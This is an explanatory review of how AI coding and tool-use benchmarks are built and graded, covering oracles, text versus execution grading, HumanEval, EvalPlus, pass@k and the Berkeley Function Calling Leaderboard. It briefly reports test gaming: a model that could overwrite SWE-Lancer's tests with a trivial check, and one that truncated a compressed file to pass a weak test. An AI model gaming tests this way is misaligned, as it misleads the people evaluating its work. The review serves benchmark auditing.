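# Automatically generated, execution-checked benchmarks for AI coding and tool use, compared with hand-curated and string-matched ones

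## How a benchmark for code and tool use is built and graded

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, chiefly large language models, and to track progress from one model to the next. In a coding benchmark, the model writes or repairs software. In a tool-use benchmark, it carries out a request by calling existing functions, such as one that books a flight or cancels an order. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) counted 273 software engineering benchmarks since 2014, about a third of them for code generation.

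### Two small tasks and their parts

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presents HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, each stored with a solution. In one very simple problem, the model receives the first line of a function, `def incr_list(l: list)`, a one-line instruction to return the list with every element increased by 1, and two worked examples, one of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model has to write the rest of the function. Codex, the paper's model, did this correctly with `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. To grade an answer, a program runs it in a sandbox, where faulty or malicious code can do no harm, and checks what it returns on several inputs. Programmers call these checks unit tests.

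Tool-use tasks need more setup. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 1,000 orders in its database and 15 tools for reading and changing the records. In one task, a customer played by a second language model wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The model under test receives the shop's policy and tools and must get everything else from the conversation and the database. It passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

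Both tasks have the same four parts.

| Part | Coding task | Tool-use task |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the instructions the model receives | First line, description, two examples | Shop policy and the customer's messages |
| Environment: where the answer runs or acts | Python in a sandbox | Database, tools, simulated customer |
| Reference solution: the answer the makers hold to be correct | The function body stored with the problem | One call that returns the bottle |
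| Oracle: whatever decides if an answer is right | Unit tests | Expected final database and two amounts |

"Oracle" is an old term from software testing. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. An oracle often comes from the reference solution but is distinct from it. In the shop task, running the reference call produces the expected database, whereas the unit tests for `incr_list` would work equally well without a stored solution.

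Larger tasks have the same parts. In *terminal tasks*, a model works at a command line. Each task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) consists of a written instruction, a packaged computer environment, a configuration file and an oracle, and a model may take hundreds of steps to finish it. When a model has that much freedom, flaws in the environment can make the grade wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a model could overwrite the test files in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs. A model that replaced the tests with a check that 1 equals 1 would score 100% without doing any of the work.

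### Three separate choices

Terms like "hand-made" and "automatic" do not distinguish between three decisions: who writes the task, who writes the oracle, and how the grader compares an answer with the oracle.

In a hand-curated benchmark, people write the tasks or select and check them one by one. In a mined benchmark, the makers collect tasks and tests from the history of existing software. SWE-bench, for example, uses a reported issue from a public project as the specification and the developers' own fix as the reference solution, usually called the "gold patch". In a generated benchmark, a program or a language model produces the tasks, the tests or both. For example, software agents wrote the requests, tests and gold patches for the 200 tasks in *SWE-Future* (2026).

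The oracle can have a different author from the task. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents write new tests for tasks that other people had published, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. The source of the expected answer also matters. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A test may require it to answer "no" for 1900. The test's author may have taken that answer from the calendar rule or copied it from the existing program's output. The test code is the same either way, but a copied answer preserves any bug the program already had. This matters for program-first construction, in which the makers start from a working program, run it to get the oracle and write the specification last.

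Grading methods differ in what they compare. Suppose a model answers the first task with `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))`. String matching compares the answer's text with that of a stored answer and rejects it because the two differ. Syntax-tree matching parses both answers and compares their parts, so it can ignore differences in spacing or, in a tool call, the order of named arguments. It still rejects this answer because the parts are different. Execution-based grading runs the function and accepts it because it returns the right lists.

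Giving partial credit for overlapping text does not fix string matching. Chen and colleagues scored their model's solutions with BLEU, a measure of text overlap borrowed from machine translation, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Text comparison is still used, partly because it takes few resources and partly because, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes, it is the usual fallback where no unit tests exist. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of every kind and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

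None of the three choices determines the others. HumanEval is hand-written, and its grader runs code. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) generated the samples in *TaskBench* automatically. They drew up a graph of tools, linking those that can follow one another, and sampled pieces of it. GPT-4 then wrote a request to fit each piece and filled in the details of the calls. Each of the 17,331 resulting samples has a stored answer, which a grader can compare with a model's choice of tools and parameters without running anything.

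| Benchmark | Author of the task | Author of the oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Researchers | Researchers | Runs unit tests |
| SWE-bench | Software developers (mined) | Software developers (mined) | Runs the project's tests |
| τ-bench | Researchers | Researchers | Final database, plus matching of short strings |
| TaskBench | GPT-4, from sampled tools | GPT-4, from sampled tools | Stored tool calls |
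| SWE-Future | Software agents | Software agents | Runs generated tests |

The τ-bench row mixes grading methods even within one task. The grader checks the return by comparing database states and the two amounts by comparing text. τ-bench also used GPT-4 to write the code that filled the database.

### What grading errors do to a score

An oracle can grade a wrong answer as right (a false acceptance) or a right answer as wrong (a false rejection). Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never makes a false acceptance and complete if it never makes a false rejection, and they note that in general no oracle is both.

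Let p be the share of tasks a model truly solves, r the share of right answers the oracle rejects, and a the share of wrong answers it accepts. The score that comes out is

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks (p = 0.80), and the grader rejects 10% of right answers (r = 0.10) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (a = 0.05). The right answers add 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 to the score and the wrong ones add 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the model scores 73%.

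Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models that act as graders and show when the score is biased upward or downward. The score is too high when p is below a/(a + r) and too low when p is above it. In the example the crossing point is one third, so a model that solves only 10% of the tasks would score 13.5%. The gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − r − a, here 0.85. Someone who knows r and a can recover p as (score − a)/(1 − r − a), but finding r and a requires a batch of answers whose correctness has been established by other means.

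In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) wrote Python tasks by hand, had a second author try to break each one, repaired what broke, and regraded 1,890 stored programs with the old and new tests. The repair turned 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, and that figure alone would not have revealed the problems with the old tests. But the gap between the best and worst models roughly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

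The formula explains most of this. If the repaired tests are taken as correct, the old ones rejected about 5% of the right programs (87 of roughly 1,724) and accepted half of the wrong ones (83 of roughly 166). The formula then predicts that gaps between models would shrink to about 0.45 of their true size, and the measured ratio is 0.50. The models had worked from the repaired descriptions, which may make the old tests look harsher than they were at the time.

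Audits often report the share of passing answers that are wrong, which can be mistaken for the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. In the *TestJack* study, Yao and colleagues re-examined 4,487 passing answers from five recent coding benchmarks and found that 1,545 of them (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. If every failing answer in their data really was wrong, the false-acceptance rate is 1,545 out of 5,920, or about 26%. They calculate that the solved rate falls from 50.6% to 33.2%. Because they audited only passes, the true solved rate would be higher by an unknown amount if the original tests had rejected right answers.

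### Repeated attempts

A model asked the same thing twice may answer differently, so benchmark makers often let it try several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for a task, Chen and colleagues run n attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives only 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

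A customer service agent needs to succeed consistently, so τ-bench (Yao et al.) also reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. For a task with c successes in n trials, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

Retries can also make false acceptances the more harmful grading error. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that never solves a task still has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the figure would often be lower. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of software revival by coding agents, lists 28 defects that its authors found in their own graders. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and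 two caused false acceptances. The authors had at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

### What running an answer establishes

A pass under execution-based grading shows that the answer agreed with the oracle on the inputs the grader tried. Running the code cannot show whether the oracle agrees with the request. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) defines "correct" as passing the hidden tests, which the model does not see, and states that this does not guarantee that the program meets its specification.

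The specification can be wrong. HumanEval's task 47 asks for the median of a list, but Koohestani and colleagues point out that its example gives 15 as the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. The correct median is 8, so no oracle can be consistent with both the example and the definition of a median.

More often the tests check too little. In one task from the *TestJack* audit, which involved compressed snapshots of data, a test checked only that one snapshot was smaller than another. A model passed it by cutting the end off a valid compressed file, which made the file smaller but no longer valid. Tests written by careful human authors can also check too little. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found 589 buggy programs that the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site, had accepted. Tests can also check too much, by requiring incidental details of the reference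 solution. In the first 138 tasks of *CodeAssay*, the reviewer found 59 whose tests accepted a wrong solution and 28 whose tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention.

### Validity, scale and coverage

Three measures will serve for judging the benchmarks that follow.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Zhu and colleagues divide it into two kinds. Outcome validity, which r and a above concern, requires that a pass mean success at the task. Task validity requires that a model be able to succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and a benchmark can lack it even when its comparison is flawless. In the airline half of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, so the correct final database is an unchanged one. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the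 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Scale is the number of tasks and how much work it takes to make more. Benchmarks need new tasks because models come to solve nearly all the old ones, or because the old tasks and their solutions turn up in training data, which is called contamination. When asked for the median in task 47, ChatGPT gave the benchmark's wrong answer of 15, which Koohestani and colleagues take as a sign of contamination. Yao and colleagues say they chose quality over quantity in τ-bench, which has 165 tasks, compared with 17,331 in TaskBench.

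Coverage is the share of the relevant behaviours, interfaces or kinds of task that a benchmark exercises. It applies both to the whole set of tasks, where thousands may resemble one another, and to the tests within each task. The usual measure of test coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, which tends to overstate how thorough the tests are. The *CodeAssay* tests ran 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions. When Siddeeq and colleagues made 4,008 small changes to those solutions, the same tests missed about 17% of them, though some of the changes may have been harmless.

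## HumanEval: from comparing text to running tests, and from hand-written to generated tests

Until about 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a stored answer. HumanEval did much to replace this method with running the code against hand-written tests. Two years later, EvalPlus kept HumanEval's problems but generated most of the tests automatically.

### How BLEU and CodeBLEU score a program

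BLEU, the overlap measure borrowed from machine translation, splits the model's answer and the reference into tokens, which in code are names, keywords and symbols. For each length n from 1 to 4, it computes pₙ, the share of the answer's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

usually multiplied by 100. BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 when the answer is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the answer has c tokens and the reference has more, r. Without it, a model could score well by producing a few safe tokens and stopping.

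Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The body of the reference is

```python
if a > b:
    return a
return b
```

One candidate is the single line `return max(a, b)`, which is correct. Another is the reference with `>` changed to `<`, so it returns the smaller number.

| Candidate | Result for 2 and 5 | Single tokens shared | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
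| `return max(a, b)` | 5 (right) | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Copy with `<` | 2 (wrong) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 66 |

The wrong copy ranks above the correct rewrite. Even when only single tokens are compared, the copy scores 89% and the rewrite 43%. Running both candidates on 2 and 5 shows which one is correct, but running them on 3 and 3 would not, because both return 3.

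Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair the measure by adding information that only code has. Their score is a weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU_weight compares single tokens and counts the language's keywords five times as heavily as other tokens. Match_ast parses both programs into syntax trees, drops the leaves (where the names are), and finds the share of the reference's sub-trees that the answer also contains. Match_df does the same for data flow, the links that record which variable gets its value from which other. It is meant to catch errors like a function that computes an average but ends in `return x` instead of `return y`. That wrong program scores 95.47 on BLEU and 100 on Match_ast, but its data flow differs from the reference's.

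In two small Java examples, CodeBLEU distinguishes broken code from correct code better than BLEU does. One program lacks a closing brace and uses an undeclared variable, so it would not compile. The other is correct and differs from the reference only in a variable's name. BLEU scores them almost equally, at 75.43 and 75.71, whereas CodeBLEU gives the broken program 69.73 and the correct one 88.04.

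CodeBLEU does not help with the `<` copy. It removes the leaves of the syntax trees before comparing them, and an operator is a leaf, so the two trees match. The data flow matches too. With the four parts weighted equally, the wrong copy scores about 90. The correct rewrite gets 0 for BLEU and 48 for weighted tokens, so it could not exceed 62 even with full marks on the other two parts.

### Why no text comparison can settle correctness

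A function can be written in many ways, so a correct program may look very different from the reference solution. Changing a single character can also make a correct program wrong. Textual similarity to the reference is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, so a grader cannot replace text comparison with a general equivalence check. For any program P, let Q be a program that runs P and then returns 0, and let R be a program that returns 0 immediately. Q and R are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A general test for equivalence would therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do. Equivalence can still be proved for particular programs, but Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really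 Correct?*, judged a general verifier for arbitrary benchmark problems too hard to build and used better tests instead.

Exact matching rejects nearly every correct program, though it never accepts a wrong one if the reference is correct. Tests can accept wrong programs, but they never reject a correct one as long as the expected outputs are right and the description requires them. BLEU can make both errors because someone has to choose a passing score. In the example above, any passing score low enough to accept the correct rewrite also accepts the wrong copy. Some tool-use benchmarks can still compare parsed calls because tool calls have far fewer equivalent forms than programs do.

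### The 2021 HumanEval paper

Chen and colleagues argued that code written by models should be judged the way programmers judge each other's code, by whether it passes tests. They credit earlier work that also ran generated code, on translating pseudocode and translating between programming languages. They added a public set of problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a sandbox to run the answers in.

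HumanEval's 164 problems were written by hand because Codex might already have seen solutions to existing ones. It had been trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories. More than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, some of which were already in another benchmark, APPS. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the new problems with one attempt each. GPT-J, an open model half its size, solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

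Chen and colleagues found from these same samples that wrong programs often outscore right ones on BLEU. In the four randomly chosen problems they present, the scores of passing and failing programs overlap so heavily that no BLEU cutoff would separate them. Every failing program was wrong, because it disagreed with the reference on some input. Some passing programs may have been wrong too, since each problem had only a handful of tests.

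### The case for text measures

Some researchers have defended text measures. Ren and colleagues objected that running code needs a separate setup for each programming language, with its own compiler and computing resources. After HumanEval appeared, *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) raised three more objections: each new language or domain needs its own hand-made tests, a small model may pass too few tests for a reliable comparison with another model, and some failing programs are more useful than others. For example, if asked to remove the empty values from a dictionary, one model might write nearly the right expression with an extra bracket, and another might just list the values. Both would fail, but a programmer could fix the first in seconds. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests are especially hard to obtain for niche languages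 such as Verilog and COBOL, and for companies' private code.

There is also evidence that text measures track quality on average. Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate the output of several systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three kinds of task, the systems' average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.97 with their BLEU scores and 0.97 to 0.98 with their CodeBLEU scores.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each is based on only three or four systems. They also don't measure absolute quality. In the bug-fixing task, the systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93, but the programmers gave them average ratings between 1.4 and 2.0. Fixing a bug usually changes only a few tokens, so a program that still has the bug can overlap almost completely with the reference.

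For individual programs, the link is much weaker. Ghoummaid and colleagues compared several measures with test results on Codex's answers to HumanEval. The correlation was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.32 for CodeBLEU in Python, and 0.13 and 0.16 in C++. Their own measure, a neural network trained to estimate how well code fits a description, reached about 0.68 in both languages without running the code. That is a large improvement, but still far too low to establish whether a given program is correct.

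An average score can also hide how often a model gives useful answers. Evtikhiev and colleagues describe a task that asks for a list of strings to be joined. One model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is useless, and scored 48. A model that always gave such answers would have about the same average as one that was perfect half the time and scored zero otherwise.

They also measured how large a score gap must be to show reliably that one model is better than another. Developers graded answers from two datasets, and the researchers checked how often each metric agreed with the developers about which model was better. On short Python answers, a gap of less than five points was unreliable for every metric they tried. On programs for a card game, which were longer and very uniform, the threshold was two points. Papers at the time often claimed progress based on smaller gains.

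Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) made a larger and more recent comparison in *CONCUR*. They asked 23 models to write Java programs in which several threads run at once, and checked the programs with a model checker, a tool that systematically tries the different orders in which the threads can run. In their table of results, CodeBLEU does correlate with the pass rate across the models, at about 0.72, but it badly misranks some pairs. Zephyr 7B solved 4 of 115 problems and Codestral 22B solved 46, yet Zephyr had the higher CodeBLEU score, 0.53 to 0.47.

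Text measures can therefore show that one system is far better than another of a similar kind, and they can give a smooth signal while a model is still training. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for example, uses CodeBLEU to monitor training stability but never to choose between models. The defence of text measures does not justify using them to grade a single answer or to rank models that are close together. BLEU and CodeBLEU also take work to set up, since they need a reference solution for every task. Even so, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists BLEU and pass@k as two common measures for generation tasks.

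The strongest practical objection to testing is the labour of writing the tests, and part of that labour can be automated.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

A test consists of an input and an expected output. EvalPlus, built by Liu and colleagues, generates only the inputs. It gets the expected outputs by running a reference solution that people wrote and checked, so the generator doesn't have to produce the correct answers. Later benchmarks let software agents write whole tests. Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, their extended version of HumanEval, in four steps.

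**Seed inputs.** ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to generate difficult ones. Three differently worded prompts yield about 30 inputs per problem. A language model is useful because some problems accept only inputs with a particular meaning or structure, such as palindromes, which random generators rarely produce. It is too slow and expensive to supply thousands of tests, so a simpler program generates the rest.

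The type-aware mutation program picks an input from the pool and alters it according to its data type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, and removes, repeats or replaces part of a string. It can also remove or repeat an item in a list, or alter an item by these same rules and either insert the result or replace the original with it. It reuses fragments of earlier inputs, which makes new inputs less likely to break a hidden constraint. Valid results go back into the pool for further changes. The aim was to generate 1,000 additional inputs per problem, with a one-hour limit for each problem.

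Many mutated inputs are invalid for the problem. If a function is meant for positive numbers and its description doesn't specify how to handle −3, two correct programs may treat it differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems, using conditions such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded every input that violated them. Without these contracts, correct programs would have failed the generated tests.

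The grader runs the model's program and a corrected reference solution on each input and compares what they return, with a small tolerance for decimal numbers. It stops the model's program after four times the reference's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer. The problem descriptions do not mention this limit, so a correct but slow program can fail.

Because the results depend on the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared them with the originals, finding 18 defects that affected 11% of the problems. Ten of the defects were logic errors, five were mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three made the solutions too slow.

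One of the faulty solutions checks whether a date is valid. For the 30-day months, it rejects a date if

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30, in any month. The function therefore rejects 31 December 1999 as invalid. None of HumanEval's own tests caught this error. If EvalPlus had used the original solution to compute its expected outputs, every model would have had to make the same mistake to pass the new tests.

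### What the new tests changed

By Liu and colleagues' count, the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. Their starting figure is higher than the 7.7 in the HumanEval paper, partly because they counted the random checks in four problems as separate tests. One of the new inputs exposed an error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 58, which asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in order on the original tests, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

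Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models tested. The largest relative fall was 19.3% for a single randomly sampled attempt and 28.9% for the best of 100 attempts. The table shows results for five models that each gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token ("greedy decoding"). The last column is calculated from the two scores, assuming that HumanEval+ judges every answer correctly and that no answer that failed the old tests passed the new ones.

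| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong answers the old tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 13% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 7% |

The old tests accepted about half of GPT-4's wrong answers but only 7% of StarCoder's. A likely reason is that weak models tend to make obvious mistakes, while strong models tend to fail on edge cases that a thin test suite doesn't cover. A false-acceptance rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for a better one. This also means that thin tests can exaggerate progress. GPT-4 led StarCoder by 54 points on HumanEval and by 47 on HumanEval+.

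Liu and colleagues also report that some rankings changed. WizardCoder had tied with ChatGPT and Phind had trailed it, but both beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+. Among weaker models, SantaCoder overtook the 6.7-billion-parameter InCoder, and the smaller Vicuna overtook the smaller InCoder.

The new tests clearly removed many false passes, but these reversals are weak evidence that they also corrected the rankings. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is two problems and Vicuna's lead over InCoder is one. The paper also reports results from random sampling, which are steadier because they average over 200 programs per problem for most models. None of the four pairs changes order in those results. Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, and WizardCoder was behind ChatGPT on both versions.

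The sheer number of tests matters less than it seems. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full set. How they chose the tests made a large difference:

| Rule for keeping tests | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Run every branch of the reference solution | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Detect the same artificial bugs as the full set | 11.4 | 82.9% |
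| Detect the wrong answers of other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |

Tests that ran every branch of the reference solution reproduced only 2.4 points of the 12.2-point drop in GPT-4's score, while tests chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes reproduced 9.7. Real wrong answers can therefore be a much better basis for choosing tests than code coverage alone, but they are hard to get when a benchmark is new.

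### Thin test suites in later benchmarks

Not every benchmark applied this lesson. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited two benchmarks for *instructed code editing*, in which a model changes existing code on request. Of the more than 150 code benchmarks it considered, only these two had instructions written by people, covered general editing within a single file, and graded answers with tests. Experienced programmers wrote the 105 problems in CanItEdit specifically for the benchmark. The 108 core problems in EDIT-Bench come from real requests by users of a programming tool, and five programmers added the tests afterwards.

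| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median share of the file's statements that the tests run | 100% | 40% |
| Source of the solutions used to measure coverage | The benchmark | Answers from models that passed |

Fourteen of the EDIT-Bench problems have only one test. An edit may touch only a small part of a file, so low coverage of the whole file is not necessarily a fault. When Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur counted only the edited lines, median coverage rose to 85.7%, though in 11 of the 91 problems they could measure, the tests ran none of those lines. They examined the 39 problems with coverage below 75% and judged only four of the test suites plainly inadequate. Most of the others had low coverage by design, for instance because they inspected the source code without running it.

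The more serious weakness is that many tests check only whether the model made the requested change. Of the 39 low-coverage suites, 59% would miss an unwanted change outside the region the user had asked to edit. One task is to add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. Its tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, also change the size of the network's filters, and still pass. HumanEval largely avoids this weakness because models write each function from scratch, so there is no existing behaviour to damage.

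EDIT-Bench's tests also reject correct work. None of 40 models had solved any of 15 problems in the benchmark, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of those problems to faults in the benchmark itself. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, when the sum is 7, so seven of the twelve models they examined failed despite giving the right answer. In another problem, the test environment lacks a file that the program needs. A third problem asks for error logging. Although EDIT-Bench is supposed to grade by running code, the test for this problem uses string matching. It searches the source code for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`, and it rejected one model's solution for using a different, recommended method.

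Human authorship did not prevent any of this, and CanItEdit suggests that how tests are checked matters more than who writes them. It required its tests to run every line of the solution, fail on the original code and pass on the edited code. The last requirement would have ruled out a test that demanded an impossible sum. EDIT-Bench released neither reference solutions nor a comparable check.

Better tests improve a benchmark's outcome validity, but they do not make its tasks representative. CanItEdit has good tests, but all its problems are in Python, and 69% concern algorithms, which account for 18% of activity in the usage data that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur compared it with. EDIT-Bench is about 90% Python. Neither benchmark contains any TypeScript, which by then was the most-used language on GitHub.

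Coverage reports would at least show when a benchmark's tests exercise little of the code, but Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a survey in which only 8.7% of the code benchmarks that grade with tests reported coverage.

Even a very thorough check can miss errors it was not designed to find. Huang and colleagues' model checker looks for deadlocks, crashes and conflicts between threads over shared data. They inspected 115 of the programs it had passed and found nine that did not do what the task required. In one, two threads were supposed to share an object, but each created its own. The threads never interacted, so they could not conflict. The checker had no description of what the program was supposed to do, so more checking of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

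### Where HumanEval stands now

HumanEval is no longer informative for the strongest models. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, reports that frontier models score 95% or more and that most of the remaining failures come from faults in the dataset. A model that scores 95% fails eight problems, fewer than half the number of defective reference solutions that Liu and colleagues found in the original set. The review used consensus estimates for the latest models because no single published figure existed.

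Companies now advertise results on other benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, lists the coding scores that developers report for their recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 95% on SWE-bench Verified and 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, both of which use tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-6 Astra include 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks.

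HumanEval remains in use for smaller models and controlled experiments, where its low cost and familiarity matter more. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to study how the wording of a request affects the code. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses HumanEval to compare open models. EngGPT2 solved 45.2% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 92.0% with eight, so the benchmark can still measure how reliably a model of that size solves problems.

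## The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard: three ways to check a tool call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has checked tool calls in three ways: comparing the parsed call with an answer key, running the call, and inspecting a simulated environment after a series of calls. It does not compare whole calls as text, although tool calls seem better suited to text comparison than programs are. A call is usually one line long, with a function's name and a few arguments, whose values often come straight from the user's request.

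### One request, thousands of correct texts

One BFCL task asks for the sales tax on purchases in three cities and gives the model a function, `calculate_sales_tax`, that takes an amount, a city and a state. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to show how much correct answers can vary. The table gives three acceptable calls for the first purchase, $30.45 in Chicago, Illinois. The stored answer is assumed to be the same as the first call.

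| Model's call | Exact string matching | Syntax-tree matching, one value stored per argument | Syntax-tree matching, both spellings stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| `calculate_sales_tax(purchase_amount=30.45, city="Chicago", state="Illinois")` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `calculate_sales_tax(city="Chicago", state="Illinois", purchase_amount=30.45)` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `calculate_sales_tax(purchase_amount=30.45, city="CHI", state="IL")` | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

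Agarwal and colleagues also considered BLEU but rejected it because it has the same flaw for tool calls as for programs. For example, a call with the wrong amount, 30.54, is worded more like the stored answer than the third call is.

The full request needs three calls, and none of them uses another's result, so the calls can come in 6 orders. The three arguments of each call can also come in 6 orders, and the model can use or spell out each of four abbreviations (CHI, IL, CA and OR). With fixed spacing, that makes 6 × 6³ × 2⁴ = 20,736 correct outputs, and exact matching accepts only one of them.

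Other requests allow more kinds of variation. A model may leave out an argument whose default value is already right, or write a date in a different format. In longer tasks, it may reach the same result by a different series of calls.

### The syntax-tree check, step by step

The syntax tree of a tool call has the function's name at the top and the arguments below. *Teaching Large Language Models to Use Tools at Scale* (Patil, 2024) describes how Berkeley researchers used such trees to grade Gorilla, a model trained to write calls to machine-learning libraries. BFCL later grew out of the same project.

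BFCL's answer keys can list several acceptable values for each argument. A key that allowed both spellings of the Chicago call would contain this information:

```
calculate_sales_tax
    purchase_amount: [30.45]
    city:            ["Chicago", "CHI"]
    state:           ["Illinois", "IL"]
```

The grader then works through five steps.

1. It parses the model's output into a function name and a set of named arguments, so the order of the arguments no longer matters.
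2. It compares the function name with the one in the key.
3. It checks that every required argument is present.
4. It checks each argument's type. The text `"30.45"` fails where the function's description asks for a number.
5. It looks up each value in the key's list and rejects the call if the value is missing. For text, it ignores the difference between capital and small letters.

When a task needs several independent calls, the grader accepts them in any order. An answer key with 13 values therefore covers all 20,736 correct answers to the sales-tax request.

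The fifth step causes most of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues studied calls that BFCL's checker rejected, both on BFCL's own tasks and on four other datasets. One model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and failed because the answer key listed them in the opposite order. Another call left out `page`, whose documented default, 0, matched the answer key. The checker does not read defaults, so it reported a missing argument. It also treated `1990-05-15T00:00:00` and the same timestamp with a final Z as different values.

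In one case, the checker rejected an answer identical to the key, although exact string matching would have accepted it. The task was to find the elements that three lists share, so the correct argument was a list of lists. BFCL's keys also use lists to hold alternative answers, so the checker treated the three lists as alternatives and required the model to supply just one of them.

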